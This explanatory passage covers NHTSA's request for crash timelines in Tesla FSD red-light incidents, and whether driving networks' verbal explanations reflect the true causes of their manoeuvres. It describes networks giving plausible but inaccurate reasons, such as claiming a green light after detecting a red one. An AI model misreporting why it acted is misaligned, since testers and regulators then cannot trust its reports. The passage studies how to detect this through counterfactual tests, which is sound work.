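NHTSA asked for much of the evidence that such an analysis would start from. For each crash, it requested a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Like the driver's display, the timeline can suggest whether perception or planning failed, but the network may have planned its trajectory from information the timeline leaves out.

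Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A general habit of running red lights should appear at many junctions, so a cluster at one suggests a confusing layout or a map error. It could also reflect how local drivers behave at that junction, if Tesla trained the network on recordings from there. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* reports that a driver in Houston complained of a car that went through red lights and stopped at green ones. This looks more like misperception, since few drivers habitually stop at green lights.

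### When a car explains itself

Some driving networks can also explain their manoeuvres in words, but an explanation may not reveal whether a car misread a light or ignored it. The explanation is another output of the network, and it can sound reasonable without describing what caused the manoeuvre. Suppose a network learns to imitate captions that people wrote for recorded drives, and the caption is "slowing for the cyclist" whenever a car slows near a cyclist. The network can learn to write this even if it brakes because of a shadow on the road.

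Correct driving doesn't prove that the stated reason is right, because different reasons often lead to the same choice. When Chang and colleagues changed how their rulebook classifies a vehicle as in front of the car or beside it, this reversed the rulebook's preference in only 23 pairs of trajectories, but a different rule determined the outcome in 251. So in at least 228 pairs, the choice stayed the same while the reason changed. A tester can look up which rule determined a rulebook's choice, but has to run experiments to find the reason for a network's choice.

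If a car slows and gives "cyclist ahead" as its reason, a tester can remove the cyclist from the scene and see whether the car still slows. If it does, the cyclist was not the whole reason, although there may have been another good reason, such as a sharp bend. If the network writes its explanation before it chooses a trajectory, the tester can also replace "cyclist ahead" with "road clear". If the trajectory stays the same, the explanation probably had little influence on it. If the trajectory changes, the explanation did influence it, but may still leave out other causes.

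NHTSA's request allows a simpler comparison because it covers both what each car planned to do and what it indicated to the driver. Comparing the two would show whether the display gave the driver accurate information about the plan, but not why the car chose that plan.

A car's stated reason for an action is most useful for deciding what to test first. If a car runs a red light and its stated reason is that the light was green, the tester can start with the signals that were in view. But the stated reason may instead reflect a pattern in the captions used to train the network. People who caption recordings of ordinary driving often write "the light turned green" when a waiting car sets off, and rarely "the light was red but nobody was coming". A network trained on those captions may therefore give a green light as the reason even when it had detected a red one.
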